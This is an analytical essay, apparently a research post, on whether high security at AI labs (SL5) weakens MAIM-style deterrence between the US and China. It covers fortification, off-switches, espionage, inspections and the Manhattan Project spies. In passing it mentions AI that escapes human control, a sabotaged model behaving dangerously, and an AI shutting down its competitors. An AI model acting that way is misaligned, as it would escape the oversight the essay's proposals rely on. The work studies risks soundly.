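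A remote site is harder to steal from because a van full of listening equipment stands out there, and raiders or drone crews have further to travel. Companies mostly choose such sites for other reasons. Lee found that they were building new training centres in places like Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming to be near power plants and avoid draining city grids. Remoteness does not protect a site from a missile, and it may make a government more willing to fire one because fewer bystanders would die. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI sites far from population centres as one of the conditions for MAIM.

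### Theft security leaves the roof exposed

The first six measures in the table make up nearly all of SL5, and none of them protects against drones or missiles. Even if a company implemented all six perfectly, an air force could destroy the building with the same weapons it would use against an unguarded one.

The protections that work against missiles, in turn, add little against theft. Only air and missile defence and burial, shallow or deep, offer any protection from a heavy missile. Air and missile defence does nothing to stop thieves. Burial helps against eavesdropping and raids, but shielding and guards already deal with those. A lab that promised not to use either would lose very little security against theft, so it wouldn't have to choose between honouring an agreement against fortification and protecting its secrets.

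### What a rival loses on the lower rungs

The middle columns are less encouraging, because air gaps, vetting and guards also close the rungs of the escalation ladder below bombing.

The government in the earlier example values dominance at twenty times the project's cost, so it goes ahead if the project has a better than 5% chance of surviving. Suppose its lab is insecure, and a rival's covert sabotage and cyberattacks would each have an 80% chance of stopping the project. If the two are independent, the project has only a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving both, so the government is deterred without anyone threatening an air strike.

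Suppose the lab reaches SL5, and each method works only 20% of the time. The project then has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, chance of surviving both. To bring that below 5%, the chance that a strike ends the project must be above 92%. The building is no stronger than before, so any strike would succeed. But the threat now deters the owner only if the owner is almost certain that the rival would attack the territory of a nuclear power in peacetime. Many governments would doubt that and go ahead with the project.

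These numbers are invented, and a real rival could try more than once, but some of the literature points to the same danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence may threaten nuclear escalation if rivals can't do enough damage to an alarming project through cyberattacks or sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. SL5 is meant to prevent theft, but it would also remove much of the hope of disruption. Hendrycks and Khoja don't say so, but their account implies that SL5 could make preventive war more attractive to such a country.

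A rival can also use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder to show the owner that it is alarmed and willing to go further, while giving the owner a chance to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts this among the ladder's uses. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that when talking has failed, early attacks can show a state that it has crossed a line. A rival whose only working option is a missile can still send diplomats, but it has no limited way to show that it is serious.

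MIRI is sceptical that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to a saved version if someone sabotages it. Even Stuxnet, the best-known success of this kind, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the two tabletop exercises the essay draws on, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on more slowly. These were games, and the sample is small. If MIRI is right, the 80% in the example was far too high, and deterrence was weak before anyone secured the labs. Securing a lab would then mainly remove a rival's way to gain time and give a warning.

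SL5 also leaves rivals some options that are less escalatory than a missile strike. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, found that most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors for sabotage. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed part. Thiergart and colleagues require labs to isolate and screen all outside data, but admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Hackers can also still attack the electricity grid. China would therefore keep some covert options against an American SL5 lab, though a country that makes none of the lab's parts would have fewer.

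In theory, a lab could stop thieves while deliberately leaving a way in for saboteurs. Instead of using an air gap, it could limit how much data leaves its network, or use a link that carries data only inwards. Either would make the weights hard to steal but still let harmful commands in. This would also disrupt the sequence that some security professionals described to Harris and Harris, in which China copies what it needs from an American lab and then sabotages the original.

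It's hard to imagine a lab agreeing to this. Terrorists and criminals could use the same opening that a government would. A saboteur might also leave behind a model that works but behaves dangerously, and its owner might deploy it without noticing. A rival that fears a loss of control over AI should not want that either.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a companion post to *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that security against insiders and non-state groups, at SL3 or SL4, matters much more than security against superpowers. A lab that stopped at those levels would be easier for a superpower to sabotage, but also easier for it to steal from. That is too little security for anyone whose main aim is to keep the weights away from China.

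### A rule for permitted protections

Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings against fortification but don't define it. The definition could depend on what a measure does to a missile strike, not on how military the measure looks. The following rule is a suggestion along those lines, not something taken from their paper. An agreement would allow a protective measure if it passes two tests:

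- **Reach.** With the measure in place, every party to the agreement could still disable the site with a small number of non-nuclear weapons that it already has.
- **Need.** If the measure makes a strike harder at all, it must also serve another purpose, such as stopping thieves, terrorists or ordinary breakdowns, and no measure that hinders a strike less would serve that purpose about as well.

Encryption, output limits, air gaps, vetting and shielding pass easily because they don't hinder a strike. Normal amounts of spare power and cooling also pass, since every commercial data centre needs them. Deep burial fails the reach test, and protections between these extremes are harder to judge.

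#### Guards who repel raiders

A rival could disable a site with a raid, which would probably kill fewer people than a missile, so guards make the site harder to attack. But raiders could also steal disks, and only guards can stop armed raiders. Guards therefore pass the need test, and they pass the reach test because their rifles can't stop missiles.

The agreement would have to limit the guards' weapons more than their number. A guard force with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles would in effect be an air defence unit. Soldiers with rifles would pass the same tests as private guards, though a rival would reasonably ask how quickly they could be given heavier weapons.

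#### Thick walls

A wall meant to keep out intruders only has to hold until the guards arrive. With the five-minute response in the draft SL5 standard, a wall that resists power tools for ten minutes would leave a comfortable margin. Raiders might also use explosives, so the owner has a legitimate reason to make doors and outer walls resist charges that a few people can carry.

The roof is probably the best place to draw the line between protection against thieves and protection against missiles. To stop thieves, a ceiling has to block sound, radio signals and a person with a saw. More concrete than that adds almost nothing against thieves, so it fails the need test if it makes a strike harder. A metre or more of reinforced concrete overhead makes sense only if the owner is worried about bombs.

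#### Shallow burial against eavesdropping

An owner might say that it buried the building under a few metres of soil to stop eavesdroppers. The soil would help with that, and the site might still pass the reach test, because weapons made for bunkers would get through.

Shallow burial fails the need test because the owner could get the same secrecy without it. SL5's shielded racks and rooms already deal with eavesdropping, so soil on top would do little to reduce the signals that escape, but it would protect the machines from fragments and small warheads. A test of reach alone would have allowed shallow burial, and the owner could then have dug a little deeper with each expansion.

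#### Drones

Drones are the hardest to fit into the rule because they can spy and because even a small one can do enormous damage. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom said an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead thought recovery would take at least six months, perhaps a year. The published report leaves out the method but says simple, inexpensive additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

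An agreement should allow jammers, nets over the cooling units and short-range interceptors. These have a clear use against militant groups, and a superpower's missiles would still get through. Deterrence between the United States and China requires each to be able to stop the other's project, but it doesn't require every militant group with a few thousand dollars to have the same power.

Blocking small drones still removes what may be the mildest physical attack available, since a drone that breaks a cooling system could stop the work for months without killing anyone. A rival would then have to use something bigger. Harris and Harris would partly welcome this. They don't think anyone can build an impenetrable fortress, but they want security high enough that the United States can tell who carried out an attack and credibly threaten to retaliate. That threat would help the owner but weaken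 MAIM, because it would make a rival more reluctant to attack at all.

Missile defence raises the same problem on a larger scale. After the Gulf attacks, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by Kahn, suggested that building heavily in the Middle East might mean putting missile defence on data centres. The owner of a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi has to worry about Iran, regardless of its views on China. Under the reach test, the owner could have defences that stop Iranian missiles as long as the best Chinese ones would get past them. Neither side could be sure that the defences met this condition, and an upgrade to the interceptors could violate it without any change to the building. The test would work better for sites far from any war, where an owner can't point to a threat from a third country to justify missile defences.

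#### Distance

The reach test has another weakness that no rule about buildings can fix. A data centre in Wyoming is thousands of kilometres from China. Few non-nuclear weapons have that range, and American officers watching a long-range missile approach couldn't be sure that its warhead wasn't nuclear. China might technically be able to strike an unfortified site there, but doing so could start a nuclear war. Its usable options would mostly be sabotage and cyberattack, which security against theft takes away.

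Some governments might reject the rule altogether. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient. A government that took this advice would be reluctant to promise that its sites could always be disabled.

### A jointly held off-switch

If theft security blocks a rival's less violent ways of stopping a site, governments could try to add a new one. A jointly held off-switch would let a rival stop the site's machines without hacking them, recruiting anyone inside or bombing the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that four included kill switches of some kind.

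The simplest way to shut down a data centre is to cut its power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes disconnecting a data centre from its main and backup power supplies. Outsiders could check this from the power the site draws, what they know about its generators, and possibly thermal images. None of these checks gives foreigners access to the weights, so a data centre can be secured against theft and still be shut down in a way that outsiders can verify. Koopmanschap and Barten treat full shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a building from a single point.

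But in their scheme, an operator who works for the owner cuts the power. A rival that can only ask for a shutdown has no more leverage than before. To replace sabotage, the switch must work even when the owner objects.

One way to do this would be to put staff from both countries at the substation that supplies the site and let either team cut the power. The substation could stand well outside the secure rooms, and the power conditioning that SL5 already requires would stop the foreign team from learning much by measuring the current. The backup generators would have to run through the same switch. But the owner's police could remove the foreign team in minutes.

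Another way is to build the switch into the chips. They would run only while they held an unexpired licence from both governments, so an owner's machines would stop if it broke off contact. A licence is a tiny message that travels inwards, so staff could bring it in on a disk without weakening the air gap or the output limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that manufacturers would probably have to harden the chips and equip them for this during production, and that a mechanism able to resist a determined adversary may be difficult to design. Chips already installed couldn't easily be converted, and no owner would want its rival to design the licence system alone.

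The switch should probably stop a whole building. If it stopped only some servers, the other government would probably need cameras or inspectors inside to check, and could use either for spying. But shutting down a whole building would also cut off any hospital, bank or ministry that uses its machines. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the continuous running of government AI systems a national security priority, and no government that shares this view would give a rival the means to interrupt them. The switch is therefore realistic only at sites used solely for training models and AI research.

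The two governments would then have to settle who may press the switch. If both must agree, the owner has a veto and the switch is useless in a crisis. If either can press it alone, a country that falls behind can halt the other's research. Making every shutdown apply to both countries would discourage this, but not enough, because the country that is behind loses less from a pause. A time limit might help more. If either side could impose a three-day stop, followed by talks, it could show alarm and gain a little time but couldn't hold the other back for long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists similar questions as open research problems, including when to press an off-switch, what institution should run it, and how to protect it from hackers or from an AI trying to shut down its competitors.

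Such a switch could replace the warning that limited sabotage gives. It would be clearer, because the owner would know who sent the warning and wouldn't have to work out what had damaged a model. But the switch can't fully replace the force of sabotage. A good saboteur can stop a government that is determined to go ahead, whereas the same government could defeat the switch by seizing the substation or, with enough time, finding a way around the licences. The rival would at least notice, and would know that the owner had chosen to break the agreement. It would then have to decide whether to strike, so the site would still need a roof that missiles could penetrate.

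The switch would also work only at sites that both governments know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 90 megawatts today would need only 10 megawatts in two years with the same chips. A rival would have to rely on its spies to find sites that small.

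## Whether deterrence needs labs that rivals can spy on

A rival that finds a data centre learns little about what the chips inside are doing. The same machines, drawing about the same power, could be answering customers' questions or running thousands of AI researchers that are designing the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to disable the automated research but leave the services for customers running. To distinguish the two, a rival needs information from inside the lab, which is the kind of information that security against theft is meant to protect.

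### The case against shutting out spies

The argument for leaving labs open to foreign spies has four premises:

1. A threat to stop a bid for AI dominance works only if the rival notices the bid in time to act.
2. At present a rival would notice mainly through espionage, because no agreement gives it another way to look inside a lab.
3. Security good enough to keep a state from stealing the weights would also keep it from learning what the lab is doing.
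4. A government that can't see what a lab is doing will assume the worst, and may attack a project it would have tolerated if it had known more.

If all four are true, SL5 makes war more likely even at a site with a thin roof and no air defences. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* accepts much of this reasoning. It advises anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence not to pursue SL5, so that states can see more of each other's projects and cyberattacks keep working.

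Delaney is much less sure that MAIM would work. He puts a 70% chance on China coming to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, 60% on China then delaying American AI by at least six months through attacks, and 60% on the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. A lab that stayed below SL5 to preserve deterrence would therefore accept a known risk of theft for a benefit that Delaney thinks it probably won't get.

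Fully automated AI research is the main case for the standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Hendrycks and Khoja also name it as a red line, meaning a step that would justify sabotage. A lab following the standard would therefore block spying just when its rivals most wanted to see what it was doing.

### Guarding against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues want labs secured against terrorists and against employees who might leak a model out of conviction, but they accept that a superpower can probably get in. They consider the public release of a dangerous model worse than its theft by a rival state. A government that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself. Once the weights are on the internet, anyone with enough chips can run them, including a group that wants help making a virus, and nobody can recall the copies.

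They call security that would defeat a superpower "implausible". They also expect that trying to achieve it would drive out foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the staff at American labs. Finally, they think it would raise the risk of escalation, because a rival that can no longer spy or hack has only more violent options left.

It is hard to argue both that labs can't be secured against a superpower and that securing them is dangerous, because the warning about escalation assumes that security would at least partly keep the superpower from spying. Partial success might be enough, though. A rival that loses half its sources, and sees the other government spending billions to remove the rest, has some reason for alarm even if a few spies remain.

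The engineers working on SL5 think labs could reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their task force has a technical group of about 100 people from AI labs, government and data centre companies, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency is among the contributors to its draft. But the draft leaves large questions open, such as whether encryption equipment can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. "Implausible" was a fair description of what labs could do in March 2025, but it is less certain as a forecast for 2029. The forecast could also be self-fulfilling, because a company that thinks the goal is hopeless won't order the shielded buildings and secure chips in time.

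The number of foreign researchers who would leave depends on what the lab protects. If it protects only the weights, it can reserve the strictest vetting for the few dozen people who handle them directly. If it protects research ideas at the same level, most of its scientists have to pass vetting modelled on a government clearance, and many of those from China probably couldn't. They might take what they know to a Chinese lab, and no output limit could prevent that leak.

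In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let one state safely disarm another that looks after its nuclear forces. He worries more about individuals and small groups getting weapons of mass destruction. This gives some support to the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that public release is worse than theft by a rival. But a state whose nuclear weapons still protect it also has much less reason to sabotage a rival's AI, so Fearon's argument weakens the overall case for MAIM.

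A theft by a state can also end in a public release. The state may guard its copy less well than the original owner did. It may also publish the weights on purpose, if it has too few chips to make much use of them and mainly wants to end the leader's advantage. Security that stops terrorists at the American lab does not protect the copy in another country.

### What a lab can hide

A thief has to get a huge file out of the lab, but a spy may need only a sentence that an employee can remember, such as "the models have been designing their successors without us since March".

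Preventing theft therefore interferes with spying less than the case for exposure assumes. A lab could use SL5 for its weights and a lower level for its ideas, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow. A rival would lose the chance to copy the model but could still learn much about the project from staff gossip, messages on ordinary office networks and conversations at conferences. It would be less certain of what it learned, because it would have to judge its sources without a stolen model to test. The measures that would cut off this information are those that protect research secrets, such as restrictions on what staff may say and where they may travel.

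Some information will come out anyway, because anyone who buys access to a model can test it, including a foreign intelligence service. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect commercial pressure to keep major breakthroughs public, though they add that a state could hide military work behind the commercial front. Thiergart and colleagues think that as AI takes over research at the labs they want to protect, a frontier model's value will come increasingly from work inside the lab and less from customers. A company in that position might stop selling its best model, and rivals would lose their easiest way to test how good it was.

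A government without good information may not assume the worst. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, which leaves room for miscalculation. Karl Mueller argues there that leaders act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, and that these beliefs matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. Neither argument implies that governments will always overestimate their rivals. Delaney notes that many influential people in China seem to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. A sceptical government that loses its sources may conclude that its rival is making little progress. Deterrence would fail in that case too, because the government would not act, and the leading lab would carry on with no outsider in a position to object.

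### Arnold's objection

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies can supply the intelligence MAIM needs, even when labs are easy to enter. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and American analysts mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. American spies might also miss a powerful new model design, which would let China reach superintelligence unopposed. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise lists the difficulty of seeing a rival approach the threshold among the most obvious differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

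Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but they don't determine progress by themselves. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold adds that spies would have to watch at least a dozen American labs, some with several sites, and that a breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report it and governments to respond.

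Spying also provokes the country being spied on. An agent who can report on a lab's progress can usually steal its methods too, and the lab's government cannot tell which the agent came to do. Arnold expects each side to respond with counterespionage and with false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is.

Leaving labs open to spies would probably let China learn more about American labs than the United States could learn about Chinese ones. Arnold describes security at Western labs as shockingly lax, while China's leading AI companies work closely with a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps foreign analysts but probably wouldn't close the gap. An American government is unlikely to accept that imbalance for long.

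Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. Frightened governments would act on bad information either way, and talks about red lines, gradual steps and verification would at least improve that information. They also think there would be time to respond, since most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence. Finally, they argue that an inexact threat can still deter. US generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has yet tried to take down the American power grid.

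The reply shows that states would still be unable to see into rival labs if they gave up MAIM, but not that MAIM works despite this. A nationwide power cut is obvious within seconds, so a state can enforce even a vague threat to respond to one. But the day a lab's AI begins to work without people may pass unnoticed. MIRI expects no such day, because each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more. A government could therefore always decide that the latest step was too small to justify an attack.

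The escalation ladder makes a false alarm less harmful. If a government first responds to a suspicious project by spoiling a training run, a mistake wastes money but doesn't kill anyone. Against an SL5 lab, the government might have only missiles left, and it would need far better information than it has now before using them.

Arnold's doubts also weaken the case for keeping labs insecure. If spies often misread even a badly guarded lab, weak security adds little deterrence, while the owner still bears the full loss from stolen models.

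### Copying the model instead of attacking the lab

A spy with enough access to watch a lab may also be able to copy its model, and a rival might prefer stealing the model to bombing the lab. The rival fears domination because it expects to fall far behind. Delaney points out that a state in second place that can keep stealing weights deep into an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, may never fall far enough behind to need a strike. Mueller describes a Chinese strategy of letting the Americans reach advanced AI first, spying on them, and relying on being better at using the technology. Sabotage would then make no sense, because China would be damaging the labs it relied on for the technology.

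Theft of this kind could keep the peace better than a threat of missile strikes, which the owner may not believe, though the peace would be fragile. Theft also needs no red line, since the thief takes whatever it finds.

A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. Suppose the leader and the thief have the same weights for an AI researcher, but the leader can run 100,000 copies and the thief only 20,000. The leader will probably build the next model sooner, and the thief will have to steal that one too. These figures are invented, but Delaney makes the same point about China's shortage of computing power. The arrangement therefore depends on the thief keeping its access. If the lab catches the spy, or reaches SL5 in the middle of the race, the rival loses both its supply of models and its view of the project when it has most to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning that Russia might turn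 to preventive war fits this situation well. A lab that means to become secure would do better to finish early, while its models are still of modest military value and a rival can adjust.

Copying the leader's model also leaves rivals with the other fear behind MAIM, that the leader will lose control of its AI. The theft creates another project that could go wrong, perhaps under people who understand the model less well than those who trained it.

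Theft also rewards the state that is behind, which gets what its rival spent billions on for the price of an espionage operation. That state then loses interest in any agreement to slow down, because a slower leader gives it less to steal. Theft might therefore prevent a war while also removing the pressure for restraint that MAIM was supposed to create. AI would advance at full speed in two countries instead of one, which suits people who mainly fear one country dominating the rest but defeats the purpose of using deterrence to buy time for safety research.

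The leader will respond too. It can improve its security, which brings back the danger of a sudden cut-off, or it can punish the thief. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that the United States commit to specific responses to the theft of weights, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A detailed, mostly classified policy would guide officials, and a shorter, vaguer public statement would warn rivals.

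A government could write such a policy to punish copying but tolerate watching. Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some spying during the Cold War. The agenda doesn't suggest this distinction, and it would be hard to apply to an agent caught inside a lab's network before taking anything. The agenda also calls for deterring attacks on AI infrastructure, so a government that adopted all of it would work against MAIM.

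### Inspectors in place of spies

If a rival could learn what it needed through an agreement, a lab could keep out the rival's spies without alarming the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for something like this, arguing that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could help carry out the inspections without exposing confidential information. MIRI considers the argument about leverage circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but gets them only if the threat already works. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something it can see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, which comes close to blackmail.

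The difficulty is older than AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that has promised not to build up its arms and is tempted to do so in secret. If the other side relies only on its own intelligence services, and leaving out the discount for later payoffs, their condition for the promise to hold is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side's spies and satellites detect it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal preserves by avoiding conflict or an arms race, so it is the most a cheater can lose. G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, which is exposed if the effort succeeds or is detected first. The right side is the expected profit.

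If λ is 10%, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2, the deal holds as long as spies have at least a one in three chance of detecting cheating. If better lab security cuts that chance from 50% to 10%, the expected loss from cheating falls from 11 to 3.8, which is less than the expected profit of 8, so the deal fails. Doubling the prize to 200 raises the required chance of detection to 89%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why spying matters so much when the prize is dominance, and why a government that makes its labs harder to spy on may have to offer something in return.

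Inspections can raise the chance of detection again, but Coe and Vaynman argue that they also reveal things that help an attacker. A deal has to give inspectors enough access to expose cheating without giving their side a dangerous military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

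Vaynman and Volpe think AI is especially hard to inspect without exposing other secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's air force, but one who checks what an AI model is for might have to see algorithms and training data that matter to the whole economy and the armed forces. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

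Their objection is weaker if inspectors look only at how a lab uses its chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. Labs and cloud companies would keep records that they couldn't secretly alter, and a jointly run office would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. A summary of chip use could fit in a few kilobytes, well within SL5's limits on outgoing data. On most days, no foreigner would need to be near the weights.

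Daley's main demand is that such a system be filterable, meaning that proof of compliance can be separated from the lab's other secrets and the lab can check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced this kind of leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods work against a state. Even a bare record of chip use, combined with satellite pictures and hiring data, could reveal how often a lab runs experiments and how quickly its country could mobilise computing power. Better AI would help inspectors draw these conclusions as well as catch cheats. Daley fears a cycle in which labs release less data, doubts about compliance grow, and politicians demand more intrusive checks.

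A record of large training runs would also miss some of what MAIM is meant to stop. A model can gain abilities by being given more computing power after training, and inspectors can't tell from the amount of computation alone whether people or AIs are directing the research. They would have to look at the research itself, which contains the lab's secrets. MIRI would avoid this problem by drawing the red line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or when large numbers of them are gathered in data centres. States can watch for both mostly from outside the labs, so a lab could keep its weights and ideas as secret as it liked. But ordinary commercial projects would cross such a line too, so some of the benefits of advanced AI would be lost.

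Even a well-designed system works only if both governments agree to it. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each side had to weigh that doubt against the risk of spying. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley adds that a country which expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rivals.

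Joint technical work could start before the politicians agree, as it did with nuclear tests. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later went into the system for verifying a complete test ban. Daley wants much faster cycles for AI. They would have to be faster, because if the SL5 task force keeps to its schedule, labs will be able to shut out foreign spies by 2029, whether or not anyone has agreed on inspectors to replace them.

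## Whether fortified sites have kept spies out

SL5's physical security rules come mostly from places that have guarded state secrets for decades, such as weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies. Spies have stolen secrets from these places many times. If fortified buildings do little to stop espionage, AI companies have less reason to build them, and a rival that wants AI sites to remain vulnerable to attack has less to fear from a company that takes security seriously.

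### A closed town with open seminars

In 1943 the US Army opened a laboratory at Los Alamos, on a remote mesa in New Mexico, to design the first atomic bombs. One fence enclosed the town and another the laboratories, with military police at the gates. The town appeared on no map. All mail went through one post office box in Santa Fe, and censors read it in both directions. Staff could discuss their work only with close colleagues and had to report contact with anyone outside their normal circle, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). But they also wrote letters, shopped in Santa Fe and went home on leave, so the article overstates their isolation when it says they couldn't communicate with the outside world at all.

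Inside the second fence, technicians with blue badges were supposed to know only what their jobs required, while scientists with white badges could ask about anything and met every week to discuss the bomb's unsolved problems. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic project, had wanted to restrict the scientists to what their own jobs required too, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him that they would finish sooner if they could talk to each other. Groves did keep the project's sites strictly apart. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, most of the tens of thousands of people making enriched uranium didn't know what it was for.

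At least four people spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, and at least one more at Oak Ridge. The US Army or the British government had sent them there, so none of them had to break in. All five were inside the project from 1944 to 1946.

| Spy | Work | Investigators identified the spy | The public learned the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist, Los Alamos | 1949 | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Machinist, Los Alamos | 1950 | 1950 |
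| Theodore Hall | Physicist, Los Alamos | 1950 | 1995 |
| Oscar Seborer | Electrical technician, Los Alamos | 1955 | 2019 |
| George Koval | Radiation safety, Oak Ridge and Dayton | Mid-1950s | 2007 |

### What the atomic spies passed on

Fuchs was a German physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis and had been passing secrets to the Soviets since 1941. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, says that the British vouched for him and the Americans accepted this without further inquiry. AI Frontiers' article says that the FBI rigorously checked each of the project's nearly 129,000 workers, so Fuchs must have been an exception. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. *The fourth atomic spy* (2021), by the laboratory historians Carr and McGehee, says that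 he knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb.

On 2 June 1945 Fuchs drove to Santa Fe and handed a packet to Harry Gold, a chemist who worked as a Soviet courier. It contained a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions. The first such bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert six weeks later. In September Fuchs gave Gold more information, including how fast the United States was producing bomb material. A search at the gate might have found the papers, but Fuchs had helped work out the design and could have written much of it down from memory outside.

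Hall arrived at Los Alamos at 18, straight from Harvard. In October 1944 he went to New York on leave and offered to help the Soviets. His college roommate, Saville Sax, later visited him in New Mexico and carried notes on implosion back east. Hall's secrets reached the Soviets before those Fuchs sent from there, as Smithsonian Magazine points out, so the teenager was for a while the best Soviet source inside the site.

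Greenglass made moulds for the explosive charges that squeezed the core. He spent his weekends at his wife's flat in Albuquerque, and Gold visited him there the morning after collecting the packet from Fuchs. Greenglass gave him sketches of the moulds and a list of people at Los Alamos who might be willing to spy. He later testified that he had also passed on a diagram of the whole bomb. The Joint Committee concluded from his testimony that he could get information far beyond his duties, so even technicians could learn things the compartments were meant to keep from them. Seborer worked on the circuits that fired the detonators. Carr and McGehee think he saw only a limited part of the project, and what he passed on is much less clear.

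Codebreakers rather than guards exposed the first of these spies. American cryptanalysts read some of the Soviet Union's wartime cables and found a clue to Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950, his description led the FBI to Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass. Hall appeared in the cables too, but the government didn't want to reveal in court that it could read them, and he was never charged. His name came out when the government declassified the cables in 1995, according to the Nuclear Museum.

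The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. The Joint Committee estimated that four spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The four were Fuchs, Greenglass and two scientists from the Canadian part of the project, though the committee had no proof that one of these scientists had spied before he fled to the Soviet Union. It left out Hall, Seborer and Koval. Some experts quoted by the Nuclear Museum estimate that Fuchs alone saved the Soviets one to two years. In the museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says that the Soviets would have built a bomb eventually, but that spying made it much faster and cheaper because they could skip the Americans' dead ends.

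All of these are guesses about what would have happened without the stolen secrets. The secrets saved the Soviets time only on problems that information could solve, and they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

A similar head start could matter a lot in AI. In the period that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole 18 months' worth of methods could train the same model with about a fifth of the chips it would otherwise need.

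### A soldier, a translator and a contractor

George Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932 and studied chemistry in Moscow. Soviet military intelligence sent him back to the United States in 1940. In 1943 the US Army drafted him, put him through a technical course and posted him to Oak Ridge. He measured radiation there, which took him into buildings that other workers never saw. In 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton, Ohio, where a laboratory was producing polonium for the device that starts the bomb's chain reaction. Russian officials said in 2007 that the first Soviet bomb used a recipe for this device that Koval had supplied.

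Compartments didn't contain Koval because his job was checking for radiation, which has to be done in every room. AI labs also have staff whose work crosses compartments, such as those who maintain servers or handle security. A background check that turned up Koval's eight years in the Soviet Union would have stopped him at the start.

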